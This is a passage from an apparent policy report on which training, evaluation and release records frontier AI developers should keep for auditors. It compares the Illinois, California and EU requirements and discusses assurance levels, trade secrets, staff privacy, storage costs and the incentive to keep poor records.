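| Training: compute* | Chip-hours for each job, idle time, repairs | Cluster's usage records | Cloud bills, power readings | How much work is unexplained? |
| Evaluation: set-up* | Model fingerprint, test version, tools, safeguards, planned attempts | Evaluation service | Plan lodged outside before the test | Did staff test the right model hard enough? |
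| Evaluation: results* | Every attempt, raw outputs, scores, person or agent who ran it | Evaluation service | Outside evaluator's copy | Did anyone leave out a bad result? |
| Release: safety report | Fingerprint, authors, upload time, evaluations cited | Document store | Copy sent to outside reviewers | Did the report exist before the approval? |
| Release: decision* | Approved or rejected, by whom, when, for which model, why, policy version | Approval system | Interview with the approver | Did the right person decide, and in the right order? |
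| Release: exceptions* | Rule waived, who allowed it, scope, expiry date | Approval system | Notice sent to an outside reviewer | Did permission come before the deviation? |
| Release: deployment* | Fingerprints of weights and safeguards, time, who can use the model | Release pipeline | Signed proof from the hardware, public announcement | Did the developer release what it had approved? |
| Log access | Account or agent, records read, changed or deleted, logging switched on or off | Separate logging server | Daily fingerprint lodged outside | Could someone have altered the evidence? |

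Every record from the checkpoint onwards should include the model's fingerprint. Without it, a reviewer has to match records by name and date, and a name such as "final-v2" may refer to different weights on different days.

Approvals are the hardest records to check against a second source. A cloud company has its own reasons to count chip-hours, but nobody outside the developer normally knows what a manager approved. Interviewing the manager helps, although they may misremember the decision or have a reason to defend it. The developer could immediately send each decision to an outside party, which would at least preserve its original date and wording.

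A developer that can't build all of this at once should start with records of four things: checkpoints, evaluation results, decisions and deployments. Most of this information should already exist in the systems that run the tests and releases. Together, the records can show whether someone evaluated and approved the released weights, and in what order, but they wouldn't reveal a secret training run or a weak test.

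### What Illinois requires

The most demanding of the American laws is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Its main duties apply only to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 1, 2028, these companies must comply with a published framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

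The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy.

The act imposes no general duty to create or keep logs of training, evaluations or approvals, so a company can legally have no approval log to show an auditor. The auditor could report the missing log as a weakness in the company's internal controls. The report must also describe the information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor examined system records or mostly talked to managers.

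The act sets retention periods for documents but not for the evidence behind them. A developer must keep the full audit report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", and anything it redacts from its published documents for five years. It could still delete the underlying logs soon after the audit, leaving a later investigator no way to check the auditor's conclusion. A sensible developer would keep the logs for as long as the report.

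Some of the act's definitions do require records in practice. The threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations, as in California, and it includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold, but the total is

8 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶

To add these up, the developer needs to know which checkpoint each run started from and how much computing it used.

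Logging who can use a model is important because the act's definition of "deploy" depends partly on access. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is research, development or evaluation. A preview for paying customers would presumably count, while a test by an outside evaluator wouldn't. Use by the company's own staff isn't deployment either, but the framework must cover the risks of internal use. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

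The act comes closest to requiring a log in its rules on transparency reports. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under its framework. The summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". A program could check that a summary exists and mentions an evaluation, but not the order of the steps or whether the developer tested the right weights, because a summary needn't include the time of the evaluation or the fingerprint of the model tested.

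### California, New York and Congress

The California, New York and Illinois laws have similar requirements for published frameworks and incident reports, but not for audits. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard, but Levi and colleagues note that Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit. New York's law, the RAISE Act, therefore gives a reviewer less evidence than Illinois's does.

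California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. As in Illinois, the company writes these summaries, so a reviewer would need the original records to check them.

In September 2026, California passed two laws on who might do the checking. SB 813 takes effect on January 1 and sets up a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations", according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Working groups will help identify safety standards. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend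 how to license AI auditors.

Neither California law seems to require developers to hire an auditor or keep particular logs. The laws could still affect record-keeping, because the working groups could specify which records an auditor should expect to see. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how detailed safety frameworks should be as one of the choices California faces in carrying out SB 53. A vague framework would give auditors few rules to check the logs against, even if the logs were good.

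Federal law could replace some of these requirements. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create federal oversight of frontier AI, but it hasn't become law. Illinois would let developers follow a federal law instead of its own act if the state found that the federal requirements, including those for independent audits, were at least equivalent.

### The European code of practice

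The European Union asks for more documentation than any of the American states. The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, companies that sign must keep detailed descriptions of each model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep information about serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later.

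The Illinois retention period can end later than the European one if a model stays available long enough. A developer that released a model in March 2028 and withdrew it in March 2030 would have to keep the European descriptions until March 2038 and the Illinois audit report until March 2035. If it instead withdrew the model in March 2035, it would have to keep the audit report until March 2040.

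Signatories must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments. This requirement is the most relevant to a release gate, but also the loosest. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, summarises the ten-year rule as covering detailed records of safety and risk management. In the code itself, however, the ten-year rule follows a list of technical descriptions, and the later paragraph on key decisions gives no retention period.

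That paragraph also lets companies compile the information when the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, asks for it. Compiling old records is reasonable, but writing new ones then would resemble what Kabani's staff did when they filled gaps in their audit files after learning of an inspection. The AI Office should therefore ask for the original time-stamped entries along with the compiled account.

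The code's transparency chapter requires companies to protect their documentation from "unintended alterations", as quoted by LexBlog. A backup would guard against most accidental changes, but a developer would need a tamper-evident log to expose deliberate ones, such as the backdating of audit papers at Deloitte.

| Records | Illinois act | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No specific log, but total computing power decides whether the act applies | Training method, data sources, computing power and energy use |
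| Evaluation | Published summary of risk assessments and results | Detailed description of evaluations and results, kept at least ten years |
| Release | Release date and a summary of steps taken under the framework | Key decisions, with no stated period |
| Log access | No specific record | Protection from "unintended alterations" |

Signatories must also assess at least once a year whether they have followed their own frameworks, and explain any failures. Each company does this assessment itself, so it is a natural place to start using conformance checks.

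The European Commission's powers to request information and access to models were due to begin on August 2, 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company may withdraw from the code at any time. It would still have to meet the AI Act's own documentation requirements, some of which the code spells out.

### The White House deadlines

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord included no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December.

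By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

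The published commitments don't mention logs. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who then finds few records to examine. The January standards are a better opportunity to settle what a company's systems must record. That would leave eleven months before the Illinois audit requirement begins. Models released in early 2028 will probably have started training in 2027, so their records need to start then.

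### Four levels of assurance

Audits of the same developer could involve anything from three weeks of testing to several years of monitoring. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. The table's third column gives examples of what they would have auditors examine, and the fourth is an inference about which records from the minimum set that would involve.

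| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors would see | Logs needed | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, company statements, some internal information | Evaluation and deployment records for that system | Practice that differs from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of compute allocation and decisions, staff interviews | All evaluation and release records for the models sampled | Undeclared training, problems outside the sample |
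| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Detailed logs, compute accounting, internal messages about safety | Every record in the table, continuously | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Every record, with second sources the company can't control | New methods of evasion, compromised chips |

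AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors could properly check whether a company followed its release gate. At AAL-1 they take most of the company's statements at face value, while at AAL-2 they rely on direct evidence. One of the paper's examples of an AAL-2 conclusion is that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Auditors at this level still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that their samples are representative.

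The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and in protecting their secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments. The reviewers now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the access described for AAL-2, though they mostly study models.

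The Illinois act doesn't specify a level. An AAL-1 audit would probably be too narrow, because it focuses on one system, while the act requires a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls. An audit close to AAL-2 would fit better. Even so, an auditor who only has to decide whether a company "substantially complied" might not look for a hidden training run.

Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are very uncertain. For a company just above the Illinois revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Most leading developers have far higher revenue, so the fee shouldn't be a serious obstacle for them. The staff time needed to connect old systems and explain odd records could cost more than the auditor.

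The penalties are low by comparison. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, failing to have an audit is a violation, so the fine for skipping a first audit could be about the same as the price of an AAL-2 audit. Most of the deterrent would have to come from damage to the company's reputation.

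An audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. The deployment record would make this easy. If an auditor approved a model in June and the developer deployed one with a different fingerprint in July, a program could mark the June conclusion as no longer covering the current model.

### Trade secrets

A training log can reveal which data a company uses, how much computing power it uses and which experiments failed. Competitors would learn a lot from this, so developers have good reason to worry about copies leaving the company.

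A basic check of a release gate needs little of that information. A program can test whether an approval preceded a deployment using only the two activity names, their times and the model's fingerprint. It doesn't need the training data or the text of the safety report. Auditors need more information to examine the quality of a test, but they can look at selected cases on the company's premises.

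Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors secured, monitored devices, having them work on site, and limiting the most sensitive material to part of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want to prevent the company from watching the auditors' tests. The same protection should apply to log searches, since a developer that sees which releases an auditor looks up can prepare explanations for those releases. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried evaluation software that protects each side's information, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

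The Illinois act lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read materials on site. This protects secrets, but an auditor can't check a log with a million entries by reading it on a screen. The auditor should be able to bring a program, run it on the company's machine, and take away the list of violations and a cryptographic hash of the log, which identifies the version the program checked.

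### Staff privacy

Logs that show who approved a model also show who worked late, who made mistakes and who raised concerns. Managers could use them to judge performance or to find out who had spoken to a regulator.

The developer can replace most names with consistent codes. If P17 both filed a safety report and approved the release, a program can detect the breach of separation of duties without P17's name. Someone outside the employee's line of management could hold the list of names and reveal one only when the auditor needs an interview. But the codes offer little protection in a small team. If only three people may approve releases, their colleagues will probably guess which one is P17.

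I think the log should name the senior managers who approve releases, because accountability matters more than anonymity for them. An engineer running routine jobs has a stronger claim to privacy. The hardest case is AAL-3, which would give auditors continuous access to internal messages about safety and security. Staff may write less frankly if they expect an outsider to read every message. A developer could reduce the harm by letting auditors request messages about a particular decision instead of browsing freely, though an auditor might then miss a problem that nobody had connected to a decision.

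### Storage

The amount of data depends mostly on whether the developer keeps complete models. These figures assume a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, text stored at four bytes per token, and a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month.

| What the developer keeps | Assumed amount | Size | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event records | 1 million events of 2 kilobytes | 2 gigabytes | $0.04 |
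| Raw evaluation outputs | 2,000 tasks, 50 attempts each, 100,000 tokens per attempt | 40 gigabytes | $0.80 |
| Ten complete checkpoints | 2 terabytes each | 20 terabytes | $400 |
| A thousand complete checkpoints | 2 terabytes each | 2,000 terabytes | $40,000 |

Event records and evaluation outputs are cheap to store, so their volume is a poor reason to delete them. Keeping a thousand checkpoints from one training run for ten years, however, would cost $4.8 million, and more if the developer also kept the extra data needed to resume training. The developer could instead keep a fingerprint of every checkpoint and complete copies of only those it tested or released.

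An auditor would need complete checkpoints to re-run part of the training. The developer could keep all of them until the auditor has chosen which parts to check, then delete the ones the auditor doesn't need.

### Legal exposure

The engrossed version of the Illinois bill, from before final passage, makes a developer liable to a civil penalty if it doesn't comply with its own framework, but has no separate penalty for failing to log the steps. This gives a developer a reason to keep poor records, since good ones could be used against it.

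Suppose a developer has broken its framework and would pay $1 million if caught. With poor records the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, and with good ones it is 60 per cent. The expected penalties are

0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, and 0.60 × $1,000,000 = $600,000

Keeping good logs therefore adds $500,000 to the expected penalty. A law could remove the incentive to keep poor logs by guaranteeing a penalty of at least that amount for missing records. Financial regulators already do something similar, and have penalized JPMorgan for failing to keep its traders' messages.

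Logs also protect a company that has behaved well. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that checked its records before declaring compliance could show why it believed it had complied. The act also exempts audit working papers held by the state from public-records requests, and under the engrossed text only the attorney general may sue for the penalties. Presumably, a court in another case could still order the company to produce its logs.

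### Work that moves to unrecorded channels

Recording the actions that a conversation can't replace is more practical than trying to record every conversation. Staff would still be able to move awkward discussions elsewhere, and the attempt would make the privacy problem worse. Two managers may agree over lunch to ignore a bad evaluation, but someone still has to approve the release and deploy the weights. If the pipeline requires a reason and a link to the evaluation, the managers must either disclose the result or enter something false.

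Work on unofficial machines is harder to control. Compute accounting can expose a large amount of it, but a company depends on people noticing smaller cases and being willing to report them.

Illinois offers those people some protection. The engrossed bill requires large developers to give "covered employees" an anonymous internal channel for reports and to update the person who made the report every month. Covered employees are those whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices an undeclared training job may not qualify. But the enacted law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a violation in good faith.
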